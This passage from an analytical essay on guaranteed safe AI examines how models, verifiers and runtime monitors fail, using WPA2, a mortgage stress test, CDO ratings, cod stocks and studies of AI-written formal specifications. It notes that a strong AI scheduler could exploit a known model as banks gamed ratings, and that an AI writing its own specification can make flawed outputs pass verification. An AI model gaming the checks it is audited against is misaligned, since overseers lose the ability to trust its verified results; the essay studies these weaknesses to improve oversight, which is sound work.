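A reader could have checked every line of that model without finding a mistake. Its assumptions about the attacker were even pessimistic, since they allowed the attacker to intercept, change and repeat messages, but its description of the phone was incomplete.

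A decision audit probably wouldn't have found the flaw either. WPA2 had been in use for about 13 years, and ordinary traffic gave little sign that anything was wrong. Formal methods could model the missing step once people knew to include it. In 2020, Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a formal analysis that included key installation and the counter, and proved that the repaired protocol resists this kind of attack.

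### Prompts and incident records

Auditors can look for omissions systematically by working through a list of things people tend to forget. Slovic and colleagues collected six ways experts overlook or misjudge paths to disaster. The questions about the grid are invented.

| What experts overlook | Past case | Question for the grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human error | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems | Could a dispatcher misread an alarm and override a safe schedule? |
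| Limits of current science | People used the pesticide DDT widely before scientists had considered its side effects | Which equipment is too new for anyone to know how it ages? |
| How the whole system behaves | In DC-10 aircraft, loss of pressure in the cargo hold destroyed vital controls | Could a battery fire cut the cables to the control room? |
| Slow, cumulative damage | Researchers were slow to discover what acid rain does to ecosystems | Does repeated heating weaken a line? |
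| How people respond to safety measures | Dams and levees encouraged building on flood plains, and average yearly losses rose | Will operators run lines closer to their limits because schedules have certificates? |
| Common causes | One fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged all five emergency core cooling systems | Which separate lines share a tower? |

The chemical industry has a related method, the hazard and operability study, in which a team applies words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow in a design. This works well for finding unusual values of quantities already in the diagram, but it is less likely to identify a quantity the diagram omits. For example, a reviewer considering "more load" won't think of air temperature unless she already knows that heat matters.

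Any list of prompts also leaves out some problems, which belong under "all other problems". An auditor who has answered all six questions may feel finished, much as the students felt that three branches covered most of what can go wrong with a car.

Incident records can show how much a model is missing even when nobody knows what it is missing. When the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who were certain they had solved the serious problems that arose during construction. Slovic and colleagues note that engineers typically didn't even calculate failure probabilities for new dams, although about one dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled. That rate includes failures from every cause, including those a model might omit. If a model puts this risk at one in 100,000 for a particular dam, an auditor can ask whether the dam is really more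 than 300 times safer than average or the model leaves out most of what destroys dams.

The comparison needs a record of similar systems, and no such record exists for a grid run by a new kind of AI system. People also tend to treat the worst event they have seen as the worst possible. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains seem to be "very much prisoners of their experience".

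### Residuals and runtime monitors

An omitted variable may show up as a residual, the difference between a measurement and the model's prediction. Suppose factories close for a holiday on a freezing evening, so the load is only 300 MW when the air is at 0 °C. The line's temperature will be 30 °C, but the model predicts 48 °C. An analyst who plots many such residuals against air temperature will see a clear pattern.

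She can do this only if somebody has recorded air temperature and the records include evenings when the usual link between cold and demand did not hold. A modeler may also be tempted to make the residual disappear. For example, a modeler who notices poor predictions on holidays might add a "holiday correction", which improves the fit, but the model will still be wrong on the next hot afternoon.

A runtime monitor can look for these discrepancies as they happen. On the hot afternoon, before the batteries start charging, the line carries 300 MW and is already at 65 °C, while the model predicts 48 °C. A monitor that compares the two temperatures could prevent the charging, even if nobody knows why the model is wrong. But the line needs a thermometer, because if the operator measures only power flows, every reading will match the schedule while the line overheats.

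The operator also has to decide how large a discrepancy should trigger an alarm. If each of 100 lines triggers a false alarm once every 1,000 hours on average, she will get 876 a year, more than two a day. She may start to ignore them, or raise the threshold until the monitor misses real problems.

An alarm is useful only if there is a safe response to it. In their self-driving car example, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a backup system with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The monitor should act before the car leaves the conditions that the main model covers.

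Nora Ammann describes a version in which the verifier only checks, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. If the next steps would make recovery impossible, the backup takes over immediately. This is easier to prove than the long-run safety of the AI system's plan, but it still takes a model to determine which situations are recoverable. On the grid, the backup plan might be to stop charging the batteries and start the local power station. If the model leaves out the fact that a cold snap can freeze the station's gas supply, the backup will fail along with the original plan.

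A monitor could have checked that WPA2's counter never repeats. But to add this check, the designers would have had to realize that a repeat was possible, and then they could have included it in the model.

### When a model allows too much

Sound overapproximation protects against some omissions. If a model allows for any level of demand within a band, for example, forgetting one cause of high demand does no harm as long as actual demand stays within the band.

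Widening the band can't make up for a missing variable, such as a line's temperature or whether a crew has taken a line out of service. The modeler has to know that a quantity matters before she can put a band around it.

A band can also be so wide that no schedule passes. In the earlier example, the forecast *F* is 1,000 MW and each line's rating *R* is 700 MW. For a band *b*, the local station's output *g* has to satisfy two conditions if the city is to survive the loss of one line:

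*(1 + b) · F − R ≤ g ≤ (1 − b) · F + R*

| Band | Demand the model allows | Station outputs that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 800 to 1,200 MW | 500 to 1,500 MW |
| 50% | 500 to 1,500 MW | 800 to 1,200 MW |
| 70% | 300 to 1,700 MW | exactly 1,000 MW |
| 80% | 200 to 1,800 MW | none |

The range of acceptable outputs is 2(*R* − *bF*) wide, which reaches zero when *b* = *R*/*F*, or 70%. With an 80% band, the station would have to produce at least 1,100 MW and at most 900 MW. The model is still sound, since it allows everything real demand could do, but the verifier can't certify any schedule.

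The AI system becomes less useful long before that point. At 50%, the station has to supply roughly the whole city's forecast demand, which leaves little reason to have lines or a clever scheduler.

A single cautious assumption can have the same effect. Suppose the modeler can't rule out a line and the station failing together, so she allows this at any time without giving it a probability. Even with the 20% band, the remaining line then has to carry at least 800 MW, but it is rated for 700 MW, so no schedule passes. To get any certificates, she has to claim that the double failure is rare and defend that claim.

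### Whether useful overapproximations exist

Critics and supporters of guaranteed safe AI disagree about how often a model can be both sound and useful. Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, not the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in its landing computer, but the verification did not cover a broken transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only around a fifth of the risk to software.

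He also thinks the most serious threats are too complex to model. He argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, researchers would have to simulate the human body in physical detail, possibly over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a perfect simulator, researchers would need detailed data about the state of a real body to set the starting conditions.

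Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. Similarly, showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would make it unnecessary to predict the course of an illness. Ammann accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is the usual drawback of overapproximation.

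This is a good answer to the demand for a full simulation. But the test is sound only if entering a cell this way is the only route to harm, and Dickson mentions another, inserting a sequence into a cell's DNA with gene-editing tools. A model that covers only viral entry omits it. The researchers no longer need to simulate a body, but they need a complete list of the ways a sequence could hurt someone, which brings back the problem of the pruned tree.

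Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the position paper took shape, is more dismissive. He doesn't believe anyone can produce sound, non-vacuous overapproximations, or specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. He likes runtime monitors but says they would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That objection applies more to the word "guaranteed" than to the design, because Dalrymple and colleagues promise safety relative to a model, and a monitor checks whether the model still fits the world.

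The two sides partly agree on where the approach is useful. Ammann doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, and recommends it for domains with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks it suits closed, well-understood domains. He complains that supporters cite such domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite much more open-ended AI systems to show that it is important. He seems right, since a sound model of a grid wouldn't be evidence that anyone can build one of human psychology.

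He also asks for a demonstration. Ammann's example of a successful abstraction is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot plays well, which is evidence that simple models can be useful. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from real rubber, so the robot is not evidence that simple models can be sound.

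### How a small chance of error adds up

Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the claim that the world is too complex to model. A model can include its own uncertainty, they argue, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. Their bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the highest chance of a model error at any step, puts a number on this. It multiplies the chances of being right at each of *n* steps, given that the model has been right so far. For ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, which is about six weeks of hourly schedules,

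*0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37*

The guarantee therefore holds for the whole period with a probability of at least 37%. The chance of an overload is lower than the remaining 63%, because a wrong model often does no harm. To reach 99% over the same period, ε would have to be about one in 100,000.

The condition "given that the model has been right so far" is easy to miss. Suppose the model is wrong in exactly one of the 1,000 hours, which is equally likely to be any of them. The chance of an error in any particular hour is still 0.001, but the chance of getting through all 1,000 hours without one is zero. If ε is the chance of an error in each hour considered separately, we can guarantee only that the chance of no errors is at least 1 − *n*ε, which is zero here.

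Any estimate of ε also has to include the chance of an omission. Experts tend to be too confident in such estimates. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges contained it. In 1978, a committee reviewing a major American study of reactor accidents was "certain that the error bands are understated" but couldn't say by how much.

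The students given the pruned trees estimated the missing causes at about a third of the correct figure. A study about cars is weak evidence about power grids, but the bound is sensitive to errors of that size. If auditors settle on an ε of 0.001 and the correct value is 0.003, the probability that the guarantee lasts six weeks is 5% rather than 37%.

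## Openly inspected models that still misled decision-makers

The grid is invented, so nobody can check how badly its auditors would underestimate ε. But governments and companies have based large decisions on real models that outsiders could read, and some of those models were badly wrong. The records of a mortgage stress test, a set of credit-rating models and a series of fish counts show what people noticed in time and what they did about it.

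### A stress test with every equation published

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy or guarantee American home loans, held or backed about $5.2 trillion of them by mid-2008. In 1992, Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate the two companies and told it to set their capital requirement with a stress test, a calculation of whether they could survive ten bad years. By law, the test had to be public and specific enough for anyone with the data to run it. OFHEO printed every equation and parameter in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

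Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, examined the part that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. In each quarter, a borrower can default, pay the loan off early or carry on. The model gives the chance of default as

*P(default) = e^D / (1 + e^D + e^P)*

where *D* is a score for default and *P* a score for early repayment. Each score is a sum of published numbers, one for each category the loan falls into. The default score uses the loan's age, its size relative to the house price at the start, and the chance that the house is now worth less than the debt. It also uses whether the borrower is an investor and whether she has passed up good chances to refinance.

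A reader can work out from these numbers that a loan for more than 90% of the house price is roughly four times as likely to default as one for 60% or less. The larger loan adds 0.233 to the default score and the smaller one adds −1.150, a difference of 1.383, and e^1.383 is about 4. A careful reader might also notice that a loan for 70–75% of the price adds 0.597, which makes it look riskier than a loan for over 90%. Frame and his co-authors found the same pattern when they estimated the equation from another dataset, so it wasn't a typing error. But an auditor can't tell from the equation alone whether such loans really were riskier.

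The bigger fault was that the numbers were old. OFHEO estimated them from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and used them from 2002 to 2008 without re-estimating them. With data from 2001 to 2008, the fourfold difference between large and small loans becomes sixteenfold.

About 2% of the companies' loans outstanding at the end of 2007 defaulted within two years, and for 2008 the figure was 2.5%. The published model predicted about 0.5% for both years. Frame and colleagues gave the model the actual later house prices and interest rates, so failing to foresee the housing crash can't explain the gap. Re-estimating the same equation every quarter, using the previous seven years of data, cut the errors after 2006 by about half.

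They then added variables that OFHEO had left out. Credit scores and missing proof of income, which an auditor would probably have named first, made little difference to the forecasts. Local unemployment and county-level house prices improved them more.

| Version of the model | Loss under the stress test, third quarter of 2008 | When the loss first exceeded the 0.45% legal minimum for capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
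| As published | 0.51% of loans | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | 3.7% | Late 2007 |

The government took control of both companies in September 2008, so the published version's warning came in the quarter they failed. They had passed the test in all 24 quarters it was in force, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

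Two other faults were just as easy to see. In the bad scenario, house prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters and then fell by 11%. In reality they fell by almost 18%. Frame and colleagues criticize the initial rise, because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, but they don't blame OFHEO for underestimating the fall, which surprised nearly everyone. The test also covered only loans the companies already held, and more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007.

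The General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had considered that last assumption and approved it. In 2002 it advised OFHEO not to include future loans, reasonably arguing that any guess about them would be "inherently speculative". In a paper published the same year in a Fannie Mae series, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag wrote that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard.

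Frame and colleagues think openness was part of the reason OFHEO did not change the numbers. Any change to a published rule had to go through formal notice and public comment, and the companies it would hurt were powerful. Those companies spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its 2005 budget came with a condition that its director be replaced. This explanation is an inference about motives, but it fits the record.

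Publication may also have helped the companies get around the test. In *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Frame, Gerardi and Willen wrote that publication let the companies take on risks the model handled badly, such as loans to people with weak credit histories. In the 2015 version, they wrote only that it would have allowed this. The more cautious wording seems right, because the companies' lending standards slipped only modestly. The tenth-percentile credit score among their borrowers fell from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007.

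### Ratings that banks could design for

The evidence that people exploited a known model is much stronger for credit ratings. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of debts that a bank divides into layers called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first, so the top ones can be much safer than the average debt in the pool. The CDOs that did the most damage in the 2008 financial crisis pooled tranches of mortgage-backed securities, which were themselves layered claims on thousands of home loans. In October 2008, the International Monetary Fund put the losses on such CDOs at $290 billion.

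*The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) draws on 87 interviews and rating agencies' technical reports on their models to reconstruct how people evaluated these products. The crucial assumption was the correlation between the securities in a pool, much like the share of common-cause failures in the grid.

The models worked roughly as follows. Each security gets a score that combines a shared factor *M*, such as the state of the economy, with luck of its own:

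*score = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · own luck*

Both ingredients follow a standard bell curve, and ρ is the correlation. Suppose each security has a 5% chance of default. It defaults when its score is below −1.645, the cutoff for the lowest 5% of the curve. When √ρ · *M* is exactly −1.645, each security has an even chance of defaulting. So in a very large pool, more than half default when *M* is below −1.645/√ρ.

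| Correlation ρ | *M* has to fall below | Chance that more than half default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | −3.0 | 1 in 750 |
| 0.5 | −2.3 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.8 | −1.8 | 1 in 30 |

The individual securities are equally risky in all three rows, but a tranche that loses money only if half the pool defaults is 25 times as risky in the last row as in the first.

Standard & Poor's used a correlation of 0.3 for securities backed by the same type of lending, and Moody's used something close to it. Between them, the two agencies rated nearly every CDO. According to one of MacKenzie's interviewees, Standard & Poor's had originally chosen 0.3 for companies in the same industry, partly because it gave similar results to an older rule of thumb. Mortgage securities had defaulted too rarely for a reliable estimate, so the agency used 0.3 for them too. Another interviewee said that with a correlation of 0.5,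 CDOs made from the riskier mortgage tranches wouldn't have been worth building.

Several critics attacked Standard & Poor's assumption of zero correlation between companies in *different* industries, but MacKenzie found no one at the time who clearly foresaw the effects of the 0.3 correlation. Some specialists thought 0.3 was too cautious for companies. Around 2006, a few analysts at one agency simulated the mortgages underneath the securities out of curiosity and got a correlation of about 0.8. They never wrote up the result because they weren't responsible for these CDOs and considered their method simplistic.

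The number was easy to see, but it was wrong because of how two departments' work combined. At each agency, one group rated the mortgage securities and gave them credit for spreading their loans across the country. Another group took those ratings as inputs and gave the CDO credit for spreading its pool across many securities. By then there was little left to diversify, because a nationwide fall in house prices would hurt all the securities at once. Each group followed its usual practice, but together they counted the same protection twice. This is the problem with auditing parts separately, and here nobody was responsible for the connection between them.

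The agencies handled CDOs made from tranches of other *corporate* CDOs differently. A single group did all the work, merging the underlying debts and analyzing them together. These products were less profitable to build, and their market stayed far smaller.

The assumed default rates were also wrong. In June 2006, Standard & Poor's assumed that a BBB-rated security, near the bottom of what the agencies considered safe, had a 0.49% chance of defaulting within three years. By July 2009, 56% of the BBB tranches of American subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted. For A-rated tranches, the assumed rate was 0.09% and the actual rate was 29%.

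Banks designed CDOs to get the ratings they wanted. They looked for debts that paid high interest for their rating, packaged them so that most of each CDO would be rated AAA, and kept much of the difference between what the debts earned and what they paid investors. A strong scheduler could exploit a grid model in the same way.

This also removed an older check, a decision audit of the lending. Specialist investors who bought the risky lower tranches of mortgage securities could take up to a week to go through records of the individual loans, and if they found too many bad ones, they could demand changes before buying. By 2006, CDOs were buying about 90% of new BBB tranches. Their managers often had less than a day to look, and they had to buy something to complete the deal. MacKenzie thinks this probably helped lending standards to fall, but calls it a plausible hypothesis because there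 were other causes too.

Even people who doubted the mortgages trusted the ratings. A trading group at Morgan Stanley bet $2 billion against BBB mortgage tranches. To cover the cost of holding that bet, the traders sold insurance on at least $16 billion of AAA tranches of CDOs made up largely of the same kind of BBB tranche. They were right about the mortgages but still lost about $9 billion. According to MacKenzie, a correlation specialist elsewhere in the bank would never have been allowed to take that position.

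Many investors also had little freedom to act on doubts. In one survey, 74% of American fund managers worked under rules that set a minimum rating for what they could buy, so a high rating mattered even to a buyer who didn't believe it. MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the agencies saw the danger in these CDOs and ignored it to earn fees, although e-mails released by the Senate show that the agencies felt commercial pressure.

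In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They found that one agency's model, used without adjustment, was more accurate than the ratings the agency assigned. The model was poor, but on average the agency's departures from it made the ratings less accurate, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the agencies should have relied less on their models and more on judgment.

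### Counting cod

In the 1980s, the Canadian government used yearly estimates by its own scientists to limit the catch of northern cod, which live off Newfoundland and Labrador. The scientists couldn't count the fish directly, so they reconstructed each generation from the catches. Once boats have caught nearly all the cod born in a given year, adding up the catches and an allowance for natural deaths gives a fairly good estimate of how many there were. For fish still in the sea, the scientists also had to estimate what share the boats were taking.

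Suppose boats catch 20 million fish from one generation in a year (an invented figure), and ignore natural deaths. If that is 20% of the generation, there were 100 million fish and 80 million are left. If it is 40%, there were 50 million and only 30 million are left. A government that believes the 20% figure and allows boats to take 20% again will set a limit of 16 million, which is more than half of the 30 million fish left if the true figure is 40%.

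The scientists used research surveys and the catch rates of commercial trawlers to choose between such possibilities. Trawler crews looked for dense shoals with ever better equipment, so their catch rates could stay high while the stock shrank. *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) names reliance on these catch rates as a major cause of overestimates of the stock. The government aimed to limit the catch to about a fifth of the stock each year, but later estimates put the actual share at around twice that or more.

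The assessments were less open than the mortgage test. The scientists published their methods and results, but mostly reviewed them among themselves. Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich argued in 1997 that the fisheries department's habit of presenting a consensus had hidden uncertainty and disagreement from the public.

People outside the department objected early. Small-boat fishers near the coast saw their catches fall, and in 1986 their association commissioned a review from Derek Keats, Donald Steele and John Green, three biologists at Memorial University of Newfoundland. The biologists concluded that the department had overestimated the stock. In 1987 the government appointed an outside task group led by the American biologist Lee Alverson. The group also found overestimates, but thought that the stock had still grown since the 1970s.

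In early 1989, the department's scientists sharply reduced their estimate. Meeting the target would have required limiting that year's cod catch to 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous limit of 266,000. The minister set the limit at 235,000. Another independent panel, under Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University, called for much lower catches in 1990, but the limits for that year and the next were still about 190,000 to 200,000 tonnes. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, which put some 30,000 people out of work. The moratorium lasted until 2024.

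By 1989 the model was no longer the main obstacle to cutting the catch. Halving it would have closed fish plants in towns with little other work. The scientists had also just admitted a large mistake, so a minister could argue for waiting because they might be wrong again, even though that uncertainty should have made the government more careful.

The overestimate would have been hard to spot in a single assessment. It was easier to see across successive assessments, because the estimate for a given past year tended to shrink as data from later catches came in. An auditor who keeps the old reports can make this comparison without knowing much about fish.

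Nobody knows exactly how much damage the overestimates did. Hutchings and Myers (1994) blamed overfishing for the collapse. But Noel Cadigan's 2016 model, which allows the natural death rate to vary, indicates that natural deaths rose steeply in the early 1990s, while the assessments assumed a constant rate. Lower catch limits would have left more fish in the sea, but some of those might have died of natural causes.

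### The spreadsheet behind a debt study

Openness worked much better in a case from economics. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that since the Second World War, rich countries' economies had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt was above 90% of national income. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the study when arguing for deficit cuts.

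Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, couldn't reproduce that figure from public data. In 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their working spreadsheet, and he and two of his professors soon found out why. Their paper, *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013), puts the correct average at 2.2%.

One formula stopped five rows too early and left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. This is the best-known mistake, but on its own it lowered the result by only about 0.3 percentage points. Two other choices had more effect. The study left out some early postwar years for three countries, and it gave every country equal weight, however many years of high debt it had.

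New Zealand shows how these choices combined. The spreadsheet included a single year of high debt for New Zealand, 1951, with growth of −7.9% (a typing error for −7.6%). With the four missing years restored, its average was 2.6%. The seven countries that remained in the calculation had these averages:

*(2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 7.9 + 2.4 − 2.0) / 7 ≈ −0.1*

Replacing −7.9 with 2.6 raises the result to 1.4. One bad year in New Zealand had counted as much as 19 years in Britain.

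The errors went uncorrected for about three years. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula mistake within days but defended their choices of data and weights. They also pointed out that growth was lower in countries with high debt, which is true in the corrected figures as well. In those figures, growth was 3.2% when debt was between 60% and 90% of national income and one percentage point lower when debt was above 90%, with no sudden drop to zero. The correction could not establish whether high debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt.

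The formula error was especially easy to settle because the right answer was in the file, anyone could recompute it, and no expert could reasonably disagree. Even so, the published article and public data weren't enough to find it without the working file.

### Which faults people caught

| Fault | Where an inspector could see it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt study: formula that skips five countries | Working spreadsheet | Found and corrected after three years |
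| Debt study: missing years and equal weights | Working spreadsheet | Found; the original authors defended their choices |
| Stress test: default figures from old loans | Published rule | Never updated while the test was in force |
| Stress test: no future loans | Published rule | Government auditors considered it and approved |
| CDO ratings: correlation of 0.3 | Technical reports | Critics attacked a different number; an internal check went no further |
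| CDO ratings: diversification counted twice | Only by combining two groups' work | Largely missed before the crisis |
| Cod: stock too high | Series of past assessments | Outsiders found it in 1986 and the scientists by 1989; catch limits stayed too high |

Reading the models was enough to reveal the mistake that contradicted the modelers' intentions. Most of the others were defensible choices, and showing they were wrong required facts from outside the model, such as how recent borrowers were behaving. The omissions that psychologists study explain only part of the trouble, since several of these assumptions were published.

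An audit's conclusion can also be right at first and wrong later. Frame and colleagues acknowledge that OFHEO's model may have described borrowers reasonably well in 1999. A competent auditor might have approved it that year, but by 2006 that approval would have been little reason to trust the model.

### Why a list of failures proves little about frequency

I would be easy to read these stories as evidence that inspecting models rarely works, but they are famous because the models failed.

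 A modeler who catches an error before publication leaves no story behind.

Suppose inspectors examine 100 flawed models. They catch the flaws in 90 of them in time, and the other ten cause disasters. A historian who studies only the disasters will find that inspection failed in all ten cases. To estimate how often inspection works, researchers would have to list the models before anyone knew how they turned out, and then follow all of them.

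The cases also don't show that people would have done better without a model. Most lenders, investors and rating agencies failed to foresee the housing crash, whichever method they used. Re-estimating OFHEO's equation would have given a warning three quarters earlier, which suggests maintaining the model better would have helped. But Frame and colleagues made that comparison after the crisis, when they knew which weaknesses to look for. They also note that forcing the companies to raise capital or shrink in 2007 might have made the crisis worse.

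The cases show that publishing a model isn't enough, even when the stakes are enormous and the readers include leading economists. They also show specific ways inspection can fail, which an auditor of a grid model can check for. She can ask when someone last re-estimated each number, who is responsible for the connections between parts, and who has the power to stop the schedules if she finds a fault.

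### Explicit rules against expert judgment

Supporters of formal models can point to a larger body of evidence that researchers didn't select for its disasters. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions or diagnoses of things like mental illness, reoffending and success at college with those made by explicit rules, such as formulas or statistical tables.

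The rules were about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. The experts' experience made little difference, and they did worse relative to the rules when they had information from interviews.

This is a good reason to use explicit rules rather than have people judge every schedule by eye. A reviewer who weighs the same facts differently from one evening to the next will make errors that a formula avoids.

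But the researchers in these comparisons knew what had happened to the patients or students and counted how often each method was right, so nobody had to find a fault by reading a rule. That is closer to a sampling audit than to a model audit and, like a sampling audit, it provides little evidence about rare disasters or changed conditions.

A model that anyone can read can also predict badly, as OFHEO's equation did, and a neural network with billions of parameters may predict well even though nobody can read it. A rule that does better than experts on average can still fail in a case that any of them would recognize. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who started this line of research in the 1950s, gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. The formula may be very reliable, but somebody who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore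 it.

The people in most of these studies also had little opportunity to study the rule and adapt to it, unlike the banks that adjusted their CDOs.

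## When AI systems write the model and help to audit it

The banks that designed CDOs to get good ratings had to work with models that others had written. In guaranteed safe AI, a single AI system might write the grid model and the specification, then propose the schedules that the verifier checks against them.

When AI systems write the model, auditors have more to read. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, had AI systems turn 3,037 programming exercises into specifications in Lean, each with a program meant to satisfy it. The average cost was 65 cents per exercise, and the median time was 23 minutes. If a person needed an hour to check each one (an invented figure), checking them all would take about a year and a half of full-time work. AI systems can also revise a model faster. One could rewrite parts of the grid model every night in response to rejected schedules, but people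 would re-audit it no faster than before.

The same misunderstanding can also enter both the specification and the outputs. Suppose the operator's instructions require the city to keep running after losing its largest unit. The company's engineers mean any single piece of equipment, including a power line, but the AI system takes "unit" to mean a generator. It writes a specification that covers only the loss of the local station, then plans schedules that survive that loss, and the verifier passes them all. If somebody else had written the specification and included lines, the verifier would have rejected some of the schedules and exposed the disagreement.

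### A proof that two wrong versions agree

AUXSPEC provides good evidence on this problem because each specification describes a correct answer twice. The declarative version states the conditions an answer must meet, which a computer can't always check directly. The executable version is a short program that accepts or rejects an answer, so developers can run it on known examples. A Lean proof shows that the two versions agree for every valid input.

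For example, an exercise might ask for the largest number in a list. The declarative version might require that the answer be in the list and that no other member be larger, while the executable version compares the answer with each member in turn. If the AI system writes both versions with "largest" meaning "furthest from zero", both will accept −9 as the answer for the list −9, 4. The proof that the two versions agree will still succeed, even though the correct answer is 4.

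The AI system Kimi K3 wrote most of the material. Two variants of DeepSeek V4 planned the work and judged the results, and every specification also had to pass a fixed set of tests. When AI agents then tried to prove that the two versions of each specification agreed, they exposed errors in 31 of the 3,037 exercises. All 31 had passed the tests and the AI judges. Nineteen of the errors were in the declarative version, which the tests never run.

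One of the researchers also compared 300 exercises with their English descriptions, without help from any AI system. To record an error, the reviewer had to supply an input that exposed it and a corrected file. The review found errors in 21 exercises, and an attempt to prove the programs correct exposed one more. Some of these errors were in the programs. The researchers count 14 specification errors in the 300 exercises, including those that came up in proof attempts:

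| How the researchers found the error | Specification errors |
| --- | --- |
| Review only, although a proof had shown that the two versions agreed | 9 |
| Review and a proof attempt | 3 |
| Proof attempt only, after the review had missed it | 2 |

No proof of agreement could have revealed the nine, because the theorem compares two formal statements with each other, not with the English description. The reviewer could catch them by reading the description.

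The two errors the reviewer missed were ones that a person reads straight past. In one, a formula was meant to say that for every position *i* below *n*, A holds exactly when B does:

*∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B*

Lean groups the symbols differently and reads it as

*∀ i, (i < n → A) ↔ B*

When *i* is *n* or more, the part in brackets is automatically true, so the formula also requires B for those positions, and no answer can satisfy it. In the other case, the executable version compared distances using floating-point numbers, a computer's approximate decimals. Lean's axioms don't specify how these numbers behave, so nobody could prove or disprove that the two versions agreed.

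The overlap between the review and the proof attempts gives a rough idea of how many errors the reviewer missed. Proof attempts exposed five specification errors, and the reviewer caught three of them. If the reviewer caught the same share of all specification errors, the 12 found in review would imply a total of 20, including six that nobody has found. Five errors are far too few for a reliable estimate, though, and shared misunderstandings may be easier or harder for a reviewer to spot than errors that a proof attempt can expose.

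Nobody has reviewed the other 2,737 exercises in the same way. If nine in 300 is typical, about 80 more specifications are wrong in both versions. The exercises are small and clearly worded, and a description of a power grid would leave much more room for misunderstanding.

### Mistakes where nobody was checking

Wang, Yuan and colleagues used this material to train two AI systems to write specifications, then tested the systems on the 300 exercises. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 specifications that had passed the tests and the AI judges. They found 90 correct and agreed about all 20 that they both reviewed.

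In all ten mistakes, the specification left out a limit on the inputs, such as a guarantee that the answer fits in 32 bits. The AI judge's instructions didn't include checking these limits, and random tests rarely reached the values where they mattered.

These mistakes do fairly little harm, because a program that works for more inputs than it needs to also works for the required ones. A grid model without its temperature limits would likewise be an overapproximation. Adding an unjustified limit would be much more dangerous, because the verifier would not check conditions that do occur.

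### Specifications copied from faulty programs

An AI system can also pick up a misunderstanding from what it is supposed to check. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three AI systems 903 incorrect C programs that people had written for programming contests, each with its requirement in English. The systems had to write a specification for each program for Frama-C, a verifier for C programs, without being told that the program was incorrect.

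A faithful specification should make the verifier reject the program. The researchers sorted the results as follows:

| Result | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct: matches the requirement, and the program fails | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Wrong: doesn't match the requirement, but the program still fails | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled: describes what the faulty program does, so the program passes | 48 | 27 | 36 |
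| Weak: too loose to rule out the bug, so the program passes | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Unclear | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Frama-C couldn't read the specification | 413 | 176 | 390 |

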